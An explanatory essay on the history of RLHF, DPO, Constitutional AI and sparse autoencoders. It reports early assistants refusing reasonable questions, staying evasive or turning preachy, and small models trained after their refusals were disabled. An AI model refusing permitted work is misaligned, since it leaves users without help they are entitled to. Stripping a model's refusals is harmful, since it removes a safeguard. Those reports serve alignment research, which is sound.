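Anthropic, founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees, published its own version a month later. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) skipped the stage in which contractors write example answers. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the worse one. This gave about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. In the last phase, the researchers retrained the models roughly every week on fresh comparisons. In a test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred a model trained partly on these comparisons to one trained without them.

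Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, so their results show the effect of size most clearly. After RLHF, small models did worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, a decline that researchers call an alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when they had to answer without examples, and no worse when they were given examples. Bai and colleagues warn in a footnote that anyone who studied only small models could draw the wrong conclusion about alignment. Larger reward models were also harder to exploit. The penalty for moving away from the starting model mattered less than in the earlier work. Bai and colleagues set it very low and thought it might be unnecessary.

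Training the models to be harmless caused the most trouble. Early models told users to seek therapy at the slightest sign of displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn, and the data contained few examples of thoughtful answers to harmful requests because the crowdworkers had steered their conversations towards the worst replies.

Crowdworkers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of choices, well below OpenAI's figure, but the method still worked. This helps explain the 2019 failure, because a reward model can average out random disagreement between labellers but will learn to reward copying if many of them do.

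### How good a model the method needed

| Work | Sizes trained (parameters) | Human labels | Smallest model to improve with human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 774 million | 5,000 per style task, 60,000 per summarization task | 774 million, on style |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 64,832 comparisons | 1.3 billion |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 1.3 billion |
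| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | 13 million to 52 billion | About 162,000 comparisons | About 1 billion or less |

The last column understates the need for the frontier models of 2022, because the small models of that year depended on larger ones. The smallest InstructGPT learned from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues' small models learned from comparisons of text that models with 52 billion parameters had written. OpenAI had a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, larger than the smallest InstructGPT, but a team with only GPT-2 would have had neither the reward model nor the comparisons.

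The limiting factor differed at each step. Style control came two years after the method itself but within months of GPT-2's release, so it had depended on having a pretrained model that wrote fluently. Good summaries came a year later, mainly because the researchers had learned to manage labellers, although GPT-2's poor paraphrasing would have limited the gains from better labels. General instruction-following took almost two years after GPT-3 appeared, because OpenAI still had to collect prompts and demonstrations and work out the training procedure. The main effect of larger models was to make the method worth using, since below about 13 billion parameters it made a model more pleasant but less capable.

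### Safety researchers and the larger models

Amodei has said that the new models were partly a product of safety research. In a published conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, he explained that OpenAI had scaled up its language models because "the models weren't smart enough" for RLHF. Another co-founder added that the scaling work took place within the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team wanted to forecast AI trends so that people would take the team and the problem of safety seriously. The author lists support this account of overlapping work, since five of the eight people who wrote the 2019 paper on GPT-2 also appear on the paper that introduced GPT-3.

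Amodei called RLHF "the whole reason" for building a bigger model, which can't be right. In the interview with Patel, he traced his faith in scaling to speech recognition experiments that began in 2014. He said that GPT-1 then persuaded him that a model trained to predict text could, with a little fine-tuning, do almost anything. Those were reasons enough to build a bigger model. His claim about RLHF also suits his company, which trains frontier models and says it does so for safety. But the weaker claim, that RLHF was one of the reasons, fits the dates and the summaries GPT-2 produced.

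If the weaker claim is true, models and people weren't separate inputs here. A history that lists GPT-3 under "new models" leaves out the safety researchers who wanted it and helped make it. Without them, GPT-3 might have come later, and RLHF on a capable model even later. It's hard to say how much later, since people with no interest in safety also wanted larger language models.

Amodei also argues that alignment research needs large models in general. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he described them as a laboratory for future problems, because people can ask them anything and nobody knows in advance how they will answer. He said some abilities also appear suddenly as models grow. A model with 5 billion parameters might always fail to add three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion gets them right 70 or 80% of the time. His sister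 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gave an example closer to safety. Small models may give confused and inconsistent answers to the same question, while larger ones may keep defending a false one. Dario Amodei accepted that not all safety research needs large models, but concluded that Anthropic should work on models reasonably close to the state of the art without racing ahead of it.

The change from an alignment tax to a gain as models grew is good evidence that results from small models can be misleading. It is weaker evidence for doing alignment research on models near the frontier, because the change had already happened at 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth of GPT-3's size.

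### Would ChatGPT have succeeded without it?

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and used RLHF. Soon afterwards, Christiano, who had led the team behind the 2020 summarization paper, published a retrospective on the method's effects. He thought RLHF mattered little to the commercial value of AI at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and companies could patch obvious problems in other ways. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He credited it with most of ChatGPT's success, which he valued at roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. If he is right, researchers worried about AI removed a main obstacle to selling it. Neither man was neutral, since Christiano was defending his own work and Habryka had been warning for two years that RLHF would have this effect.

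The best test of Christiano's claim about imitation comes from InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the full 175-billion-parameter model 73% of the time over a version trained only by imitation. That large margin counts against the claim that training beyond imitation makes little difference. But the full model was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts as well as the demonstrations, and nobody tested what the contractors would have achieved by spending the same labour on more demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that their own study also lacked this comparison, and cited the expense.

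*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) provides some support for Christiano. Its method used people's written criticism to improve summaries, then trained GPT-3 to imitate the improved versions, without reinforcement learning. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to human ones 51% of the time, compared with 35% for InstructGPT, each with a margin of error of about five points. The experiment used only 100 pieces of written feedback, and it shows that imitation can work well when the examples are good. The comparison favours imitation, though, because the GPT-3 model had been trained on summarisation, while InstructGPT had to handle every kind of request.

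ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, which Christiano considered significantly more capable than GPT-3. Habryka overlooked this improvement when he claimed that RLHF was nearly the only difference. Christiano thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker. He also said the comparisons he had seen between two OpenAI models from 2022, one with supervised tuning and one with RLHF, showed a real but modest difference.

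Average quality may be the wrong measure, however, because a company that releases a chatbot also cares how it behaves when thousands of strangers try to provoke it into embarrassing responses. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had used supervised training instead of RLHF. If so, the episode would support Habryka's view, but a guess is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, and the chatbot also differed from ChatGPT in other ways, such as its access to web search.

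The evidence fits neither man's claim very well. Preference training probably made ChatGPT noticeably better and safer to release than training on the imitation data OpenAI had at the time would have. But the evidence doesn't show that it accounted for most of ChatGPT's success, and since ChatGPT also needed a strong base model, "most" may have no clear meaning. Christiano made a similar objection, arguing that if one also credited Google, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the release of GPT-3 in this way, the effects would add up to far more than there was to explain. He and Habryka disagreed less about timing. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later, while Habryka's estimate was nearer eight to 16 weeks.

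They also disagreed about whether anyone else would have done it. Christiano believed that John Schulman's group at OpenAI would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was motivated by safety too, and that the only other laboratory with a working system was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. Habryka had a point about the people, but researchers outside this group were also using human feedback. Böhm and colleagues trained a summarizer on a reward learned from human ratings in the same month as the GPT-2 paper. Google used supervised methods to train LaMDA, a conversational model from 2022, on human ratings. DeepMind also used human feedback for GopherCite in 2022, but it had helped write the 2017 paper, so it is hardly an independent case. Someone would very likely have combined human preferences with a large language model before long,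 perhaps in a less polished form.

### Preference training without reinforcement learning

The original recipe is awkward to run. It needs a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed both. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), and runs it backwards. If a reward determines the best policy, then a policy reveals the reward for which it would be best:

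r(y) = β × ln[π(y) / ρ(y)] + a constant for the prompt

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that substituting this into the formula for people's choices gives a loss that depends only on the policy and the starting model. The constant, which would be impossible to calculate, cancels out because it is the same for both responses to a prompt and the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between their rewards.

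In the earlier example with two replies, the best policy lowered A's probability from 0.9 to 0.55 and raised B's from 0.1 to 0.45, with β at 0.5. These probabilities imply that B's reward exceeds A's by 0.5 × [ln(0.45/0.1) − ln(0.55/0.9)] = 1.0, which is the difference we started with. Training begins with the policy equal to the starting model, so the implied reward difference is zero, each reply has an even chance of being preferred, and the loss is −ln(0.5) = 0.69. If a labeller prefers B, training raises B's probability relative to A's. By the time the probabilities reach 0.55 and 0.45, the implied chance that a person prefers B is 73% and the loss is 0.31. This is similar to ordinary supervised training, but on pairs of replies.

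In its inventors' tests, DPO matched or beat existing RLHF methods with almost no tuning. They left open how well it handles prompts unlike those in training, and whether it suffers from the over-optimization that Stiennon and colleagues saw. DPO also complicates the argument about ChatGPT, because it shows that much of the benefit of RLHF can come from the comparisons without reinforcement learning. Christiano and Habryka had been comparing two methods that differed in both data and algorithm.

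The idea seems to have been the last piece of DPO to arrive. Ziegler and colleagues published the formula for the best policy in 2019, the formula for modelling choices dates from 1952, and suitable models and data were available by 2020. Nothing obvious stopped someone from combining them then, three years before DPO. The method mostly saved engineering effort, which matters little to OpenAI but a great deal to a small group.

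Even an algorithm that uses little compute needs a model to train. From 2023, anyone with a few GPUs could download an open model such as Llama 2 and fine-tune it on public comparisons. OpenAI had released its summary comparisons in 2020, and Anthropic had released its helpfulness data with the 2022 paper. Together, the open models and public data let outsiders do preference training without permission from the company that built the model.

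### Human feedback in 2026

Both approaches now appear in textbooks. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents DPO as an alternative for cases where a reliable reward model is hard to train. But other kinds of feedback have replaced some human comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (2022) started with models that RLHF had made helpful, then used AI labels instead of human ones for harmlessness. In mathematics and programming, software can often check answers, so reinforcement learning there needs no human judge. Frontier laboratories disclose too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much of it still relies on human comparisons.

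People's judgments remain most useful for qualities such as tone and tact, which people easily recognise but struggle to define. They are least reliable on work that people can't evaluate, such as a long proof or a large program. Stiennon and colleagues raised this problem in 2020 and suggested training AI systems to help people judge such work.

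## Constitutional AI: models that critique and grade themselves

Constitutional AI is a way to train a language model to avoid harmful answers, with models doing most of the judging that people do in RLHF. Developers write a short list of principles, called a constitution, and models use it to criticise, rewrite and grade answers. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* in December 2022, eight months after they published a paper on their assistant trained on human feedback.

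Constitutional AI seems to have had to wait for better models, since a model that can't recognise a harmful answer can't grade one. Tests on models of many sizes suggest that the method needed a model trained to follow instructions more than it needed a very large one. These tests are better evidence than the essay *Is AI alignment on track?*, which claims that the method "simply didn't work in 2020" but cites no experiment.

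### The trouble with human labels

Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to answer reasonable questions. When a user asked about the best career path for a woman, it said only that it couldn't respond. After one objectionable question, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. To fix this with human feedback, the company would have had to rewrite the crowdworkers' instructions and collect tens of thousands of new labels, then do both again whenever it wanted the assistant to behave differently.

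Sixteen short written principles are quicker to change than 44,000 comparisons. They are also easier to inspect, because nobody can read that many comparisons and work out what they jointly teach a model. In the longer term, the researchers expected AI systems to outgrow people's ability to judge their work, so they also wanted to find out how much of the supervision other AI systems could do.

### Answer, critique, revision

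The revision stage starts with a model that RLHF has already made helpful, using comparisons of helpfulness only. This model does almost anything a user asks, including things it shouldn't. The researchers use it to produce new training data:

1. They give the model a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a (fictional) app called VeryEasyHack.
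2. They ask the model to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. It writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises strongly against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
4. They repeat the critique and revision with differently worded instructions, for four rounds in all.
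5. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the original prompts paired with the revised answers.

The training data leaves out the critiques and the original answer, so the new model learns to give the revised answer straight away. The instructions for each round come from one of 16 principles, chosen at random. Many describe harm in general terms, while others concern particular problems such as sexism or criminal advice. The model sometimes wrote a critique when the researchers wanted a revision, so they showed it a few worked examples first.

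People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model wrote the other 140,335. Four rounds of revision for each prompt produced about 731,000 revised answers. The researchers also trained the new model on the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests, to keep it useful.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision condemns theft and suggests food banks. The third critique is that the answer should condemn theft more strongly, and the fourth is that so much talk of illegality may be too intense for young children. Adding more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores, but the researchers found that it made the answers more varied. Varied answers help reinforcement learning because it can only reinforce behaviour that the model already shows occasionally.

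### Grading by multiple choice

The grading stage follows the usual RLHF procedure, except that a model supplies the harmlessness labels. The model from the revision stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model then receives the conversation, a principle and the two answers, marked A and B, and judges which answer fits the principle better. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". In the basic version, the feedback model is an ordinary pretrained model given a few worked examples. The researchers take the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" as the next word and rescale them to add up to 1.

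Suppose that both answers to the wifi question refuse, but B goes on to mention that many people never change their default password. The feedback model might give "A" a probability of 0.54 and "B" a probability of 0.06, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. The reward model learns to predict this split, instead of simply learning that A won. Under the formula from 2017, it predicts a probability p for A when A's reward exceeds B's by

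gap = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Training therefore pushes the two rewards toward a gap of 2.20 when the label is 0.9. If the label is 1, no finite gap is large enough, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart. The researchers found that the softer labels worked much better.

This caused a problem when the researchers tried chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step before it answers. The model usually named a winner at the end of its reasoning, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the policy trained on them gave extreme answers. The researchers solved this by limiting every label to between 0.4 and 0.6. Even the most confident label then corresponds to a gap of only 0.41 between the two responses' scores.

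The AI model labeled 182,831 comparisons. The researchers mixed these with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning. People still supplied about 43% of the comparisons, in addition to all those used earlier to train the starting model to be helpful.

When training went on too long, the model became preachy or ended its replies with reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

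Scott Alexander's post *Constitutional AI*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how a model can improve by consulting its own opinions. GPT-4 can write a decent essay on why racism is bad and still give a racist answer, because it knows much more about ethics than it acts on. The training gets the model to act on what it knows. If he is right, the method can't teach a model a moral distinction that it doesn't already recognise, which is one reason to expect better models to help.

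### How much it improved the assistant

Crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose between their replies. They judged the models from the grading stage less harmful than an assistant trained on human harmlessness labels, at a given level of helpfulness. These models almost never dodged a question. The model from the revision stage alone was less harmful than the one trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than the assistant trained on human labels.

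The comparison favoured the new method. Anthropic had told the crowdworkers in these tests to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. The human labels dated from before that instruction and probably rewarded evasion, as the researchers acknowledge, so the older assistant was judged by a standard it hadn't been trained to meet. A fairer test would have used new human labels collected under the new instructions, but that would have required the time and money the researchers hoped to save. The result shows that AI labels were good enough to train on, but not that they were better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

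### Evidence that the method needed a capable model

Before training anything, the researchers tested whether models could pick the better of two answers. They used 438 pairs of answers that Anthropic staff had written or chosen and then judged. Models already picked the better answer more than 90% of the time on the older half of these, so the researchers had added 217 harder pairs that mostly concerned subtle harms. Larger models were more accurate, and step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy a good deal further. The largest model they tested had 52 billion parameters, and they expected still larger ones to compete with the reward model they used as a benchmark, which was trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

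That is good evidence that better models grade better, but accuracy rose gradually, with no clear size at which grading became possible. The training also succeeded with feedback models of 52 billion parameters or fewer, so it didn't require a model that matched the human-trained one.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI reported stronger evidence for a threshold in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (June 2022). They trained five models of different abilities to summarise some aspect of a text, find flaws in the summaries and correct them. More capable models wrote critiques that people more often found helpful, even though their own summaries were harder to fault. People could find something wrong with over 85% of the weakest model's summaries and under 70% of the strongest's. Large models improved their summaries by revising them, while small ones gained little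 or nothing. When the researchers made the small models accept every revision, the summaries got much worse.

Saunders and colleagues concluded that models had "only recently reached a scale where critiquing on realistic tasks is possible". They cautioned that the trend with scale was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetizing words. Their five models differed in pretraining data as well as size, and the training examples contained more critiques of the larger models' work.

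Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) looked for a threshold more directly in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. By moral self-correction, they mean avoiding a harmful output when told to. They tested eight models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same human feedback, by asking each one questions with and without an instruction to avoid stereotypes. They concluded that the ability appears at 22 billion parameters.

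One of their tests is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi on a phone, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable with the technology. The right answer is that nobody can tell. At 175 billion parameters, the instruction cut a measure of bias by about 43%, and the instruction and step-by-step reasoning together cut it by about 84%. But models smaller than 22 billion parameters showed almost no bias on this test, so they had little to correct.

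In another test, which avoids this problem, the models had to fill in a missing pronoun, as in a sentence about a nurse whose shift is ending. Without the instruction, models of every size tended to choose "her" more often for jobs that more women hold, with a correlation of about 0.6. The instruction reduced the correlation only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. This is the cleanest evidence that size mattered, although it comes from a single narrow task.

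A model could follow the instruction and still judge badly. When a law professor asked whether to admit a student, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than a white one with the same record. With the instruction and step-by-step reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student.

The amount of RLHF mattered as well as model size. On the taxi questions, more RLHF reduced the largest model's bias, most of all when the model was given the instruction. Ganguli and colleagues connect their results to Constitutional AI and attribute both to large models that have had "a modest amount of RLHF training to be helpful".

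### Critiques turned out to be optional

Writing a good critique seems to be the hardest part of the method for a model. Anthropic's researchers tested whether the critique was necessary by having models revise their answers without one and scoring the results with a reward model. Writing a critique first made small models' revisions clearly less harmful, but the benefit for large models was barely noticeable.

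The researchers often found the 52-billion-parameter model's critiques inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions that followed were still mostly less harmful than the original answers. They kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. OpenAI similarly found that having a model revise a summary eight times without a critique, and keeping the version it rated best, worked about as well as revising with a good critique, and possibly better.

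So the revision stage depended more on a model's ability to rewrite an answer as instructed than on its skill at criticism. That may also explain why small models gained from revision at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. A model can make an answer about burglary harmless by replacing it with a polite refusal, but to correct a summary it has to understand the text.

### AI labels against human labels

Anthropic hadn't compared human and AI labels under equal conditions, but Google researchers did the next year. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 model on comparisons from OpenAI and Anthropic's public datasets, using either the original human labels or labels from the largest PaLM 2. They also tried using the smallest model as the labeller. In a further variant, it scored each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning,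 with no separate reward model. The baseline was the same small model before any preference training.

| Source of the feedback | Summaries preferred to the baseline's | Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | Replies judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | n/a | n/a | 64% |
| People | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| Largest model, comparisons | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| Smallest model, comparisons | 68% | not tested | not tested |
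| Smallest model, direct scores | 74% | 66% | not tested |

Human and AI labels did equally well on summaries and helpful replies. AI labels did better on harmlessness, but that gap is harder to interpret. The human labels came from Anthropic's earlier dataset, which favoured evasive replies, and the evaluators only had to say whether a reply was harmful, so the test did not penalise useless refusals. The difference may reflect that dataset rather than a general advantage of AI judges.

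The results for the smallest model are the most relevant to whether the method had to wait for large models. The largest model agreed with people's choices between summaries 78.0% of the time, a middle-sized one 73.8%, and the smallest only 62.7%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Yet people preferred summaries from a model trained on the smallest model's labels to the baseline's 68% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the result with the largest model's labels. As with Anthropic's crowdworkers, random mistakes in the labels seem to have done little harm. A consistent bias is more dangerous, and small models tend to favour an answer because of its position. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

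In the experiment on helpful replies, the model that gave the scores was exactly the one the researchers then trained, so it improved without a larger model grading its answers. But Google had already trained it to follow instructions and hasn't published its size, so "smallest" may not mean small by the standards of 2020.

### Small models with large teachers

Researchers have since tried Constitutional AI on small models that anyone can download. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, ran both stages on Llama 3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization in place of reinforcement learning. The share of harmful test requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The model's score for ordinary conversation also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, and it sometimes ended its replies with a long string of friendly goodbyes.

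Zhang takes the goodbyes as a sign that small models struggle to improve themselves. The immediate cause was that many of the revised answers contained repeated emojis, from which the model learned to repeat itself. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model might have been less affected by such data, but filtering out the emojis would cost much less than using a larger model, and Zhang recommends something similar. The experiment didn't include a larger model for comparison, so it can't show that size was the problem.

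Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested only the critique and revision steps, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first disabled each model's refusals, then tested whether it could make its own answers to 90 harmful requests less harmful. The two models based on Llama improved greatly. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved little, often because their critiques didn't identify any harm, and some critiques even suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. However, disabling the refusals had damaged these two models more. Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgment fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, so the results partly reflect that damage. Even so, Qwen could still identify most harmful behaviour in multiple-choice questions, the format the grading stage uses.

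Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, found that an even smaller model, Microsoft's Phi-3 with 3.8 billion parameters, gave fairer answers on a version of the stereotype tests when told to avoid stereotypes. On the question-answering test it did better than Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They credit Phi-3's safety training. Models with 1 billion parameters or fewer didn't benefit, and two versions of GPT-2 couldn't answer in the right format. The study can't separate the effect of size from that of training, because the models came from different families. But it does show that a model doesn't need 22 billion parameters to correct itself in this way. Some researchers doubt that this ability amounts to moral understanding at any size. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues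 from models' behaviour and internal activity that they aren't morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback.

Most of today's small models have had help from larger ones. No model comparable to GPT-4 existed in 2020, so a model with 8 billion parameters or fewer might not have been enough then, even if one is enough now. Zhang used examples written by GPT-4 to teach Llama to hold a conversation, and had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, grade the answers. Only the critiques and revisions came from Llama alone. The best of Chacón Menke and Phan's four models had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. *Zephyr* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained on larger models' outputs, without any human annotation, and beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on a conversation benchmark.

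Lee and colleagues' self-scoring model is the best counterexample, since it had no larger model to grade its answers. But it too came from 2023 and benefited from three years of improvements in pretraining and instruction data. Nobody seems to have tested a small model built only with the data and methods of 2020, which would be the most informative case. Until someone does, the small-model results are evidence that good training can make up for small size, but not that the method would have worked earlier.

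### Ideas, prompts, money and people

The idea of using AI to help supervise AI was several years old. By 2018 researchers had proposed debate, iterated amplification (in which a person works with AI assistants to answer questions that the person couldn't answer alone) and recursive reward modelling (in which AI assistants help people evaluate a more capable system). But in all three, a person still did some of the judging. None replaced the human labeller with a model and a list of principles, so 2018 is too early a starting date for this method.

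The revision stage had closer precursors. Anthropic's researchers call several methods from 2021 and 2022 "very similar" to it, including the one that improved GPT-3's summaries with written feedback. By 2021, other researchers had reported that GPT-2 could recognise stereotypes and toxic language in its own text when asked, and that larger versions did so more accurately. For the grading stage, Lee and colleagues cite nothing earlier than Anthropic's work. The lag was therefore a year or two for revision and close to zero for grading, which suggests that at least part of the idea was new in 2022.

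Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks models to reason step by step, was also new that year. It made the grading more accurate on the 438 pairs, but the final models trained with it were only slightly less harmful than those trained without it, and slightly less helpful. Anthropic could have published much the same result without it.

The method's low cost explains its appeal better than its timing. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. But Anthropic had already paid for human harmlessness labels, so a lack of money hadn't stopped it from training a harmless assistant. The method also needed little computing by Anthropic's standards. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If each of the roughly 1.5 million critiques and revisions involved 700 tokens, a 52-billion-parameter model would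 have needed a little over one petaflop/s-day to produce them, a tiny fraction of what pretraining GPT-3 took.

The people were already there too. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the main ideas with three colleagues, including Bai, the lead author of the April paper on human feedback. Many of the other contributors had also worked on that paper.

The remaining factor is the helpful model, since the revision stage needs a model that already follows instructions. Anthropic's RLHF work had produced one by April 2022, and OpenAI had one at about the same time. Constitutional AI followed within eight months, and the researchers must have spent much of that time on the experiments. So the helpful model was probably the limiting factor for the revision stage. It counts as a new model, but alignment researchers had made it from a pretrained one, so an earlier alignment advance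 made this one possible.

The case is weaker for the grading stage, because a pretrained model can grade answers after seeing a few worked examples. GPT-3 was available from 2020 and had more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's largest feedback model, though its pretraining was older. It might have graded well enough, given how low an accuracy worked for Lee and colleagues. If so, the grading stage needed a new idea rather than a new model.

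### AI feedback and written principles in 2025 and 2026

AI feedback has become a standard tool. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a complement to, or replacement for, human feedback when human labels are scarce, costly or inconsistent. Small groups can use it too, and Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* gives a complete recipe for open models.

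According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), many systems still keep some human supervision to maintain quality. They do so because AI feedback replaces the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. Any consistent difference between the two carries over into the reward model, no matter how many AI labels are collected. Researchers are therefore studying how to combine plentiful AI labels with a small number of careful human ones.

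The principles have changed more than the labelling has. Anthropic's researchers improvised their 16 principles for research and wrote that a wider group of people should draw up later ones. Developers have since chosen principles to suit their own purposes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the example of Apertus, a model that the Swiss AI Initiative aligned with principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values. In 2023, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a list of principles drawn partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026, it replaced the list with a much longer document that explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants.

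OpenAI has published a similar document, the Model Spec, since 2024. In December of that year it introduced deliberative alignment, a training method with two stages much like Anthropic's. In the first, a model that reasons before answering responds to prompts that include the relevant safety policy. Another model grades the responses against the policy, and OpenAI fine-tunes the original model on the good ones with the policy removed from the prompts, so that it learns to recall the rules. The second stage is reinforcement learning, again with a model as the judge.

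These later versions probably depend on better models more than the original did. A model can pick the less harmful of two answers with one short principle and slightly better accuracy than guessing, but to apply pages of policy to an unusual request, it has to find the relevant passage and weigh it against others. The later versions also make it easier to train a model without anyone reading much of what it writes. Anthropic's researchers warned in 2022 that developers who no longer needed human labellers might release systems that people hadn't properly tested or observed.

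## Sparse autoencoders: an old algorithm applied to language models

RLHF and Constitutional AI change a model's answers without showing how the model produces them. Interpretability researchers try to find out by studying the model's internal activity. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. They call each item a feature, and ideally it stands for one recognisable concept.

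In September and October 2023, two teams reported that sparse autoencoders could find such features in language models. The mathematics dated from the 1990s, and both teams studied models smaller than GPT-2, so it isn't obvious why nobody had done it years earlier.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Inside a layer, the token's state is a list of numbers, and in some parts of the model each number is the output of one unit, called a neuron. Few neurons stand for a single concept, so researchers can't tell which concepts the model is representing just by reading the list. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and had already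 found them in image models, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

This matters for safety because some researchers hope to list every concept a model uses and check the list for dangerous behaviour such as deception. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) call this an "ambitious dream" in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A list of neurons can't be used for this check if one neuron can mean four unrelated things.

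### Three concepts in two dimensions

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of neuron activity instead of its own neuron. A direction is a particular mixture of neurons.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example in which two neurons represent three colours. Red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), where each number is the activity of one neuron. Drawn as arrows, the colours have equal length and are 120 degrees apart. To measure how much of a colour is present, we multiply each neuron's activity by the colour's matching coordinate and add the results. If only red is present, the activity is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for red, −0.5 for green and −0.5 for blue. The false readings for green and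 blue are called interference. Both are negative, so the standard ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them and leaves red at 1.

The neurons are much harder to interpret than the colours. The first neuron is equally active for green and blue, and the second neuron's activity rises for green and falls for blue.

The scheme works poorly when colours appear together. Red and green add up to (0.5, 0.87), which gives readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the model gets the right colours at half strength. All three colours cancel out to (0, 0), which looks the same as no colour. Superposition therefore suits sparse concepts, meaning ones that are usually absent. If each colour appears 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 1% of cases where any colour appears. Many concepts in language are sparse. For example, very few words in a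 large body of text refer to any particular person.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can learn this scheme by themselves. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five invented concepts into two numbers and then recover them. When the concepts were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger spaces have far more room, because the number of directions almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

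### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

If a model does store concepts this way, the remaining problem is to find the directions when nobody knows what the concepts are. Let x be the list of numbers that makes up the model's state at one token. Cunningham and colleagues use an autoencoder with two steps:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

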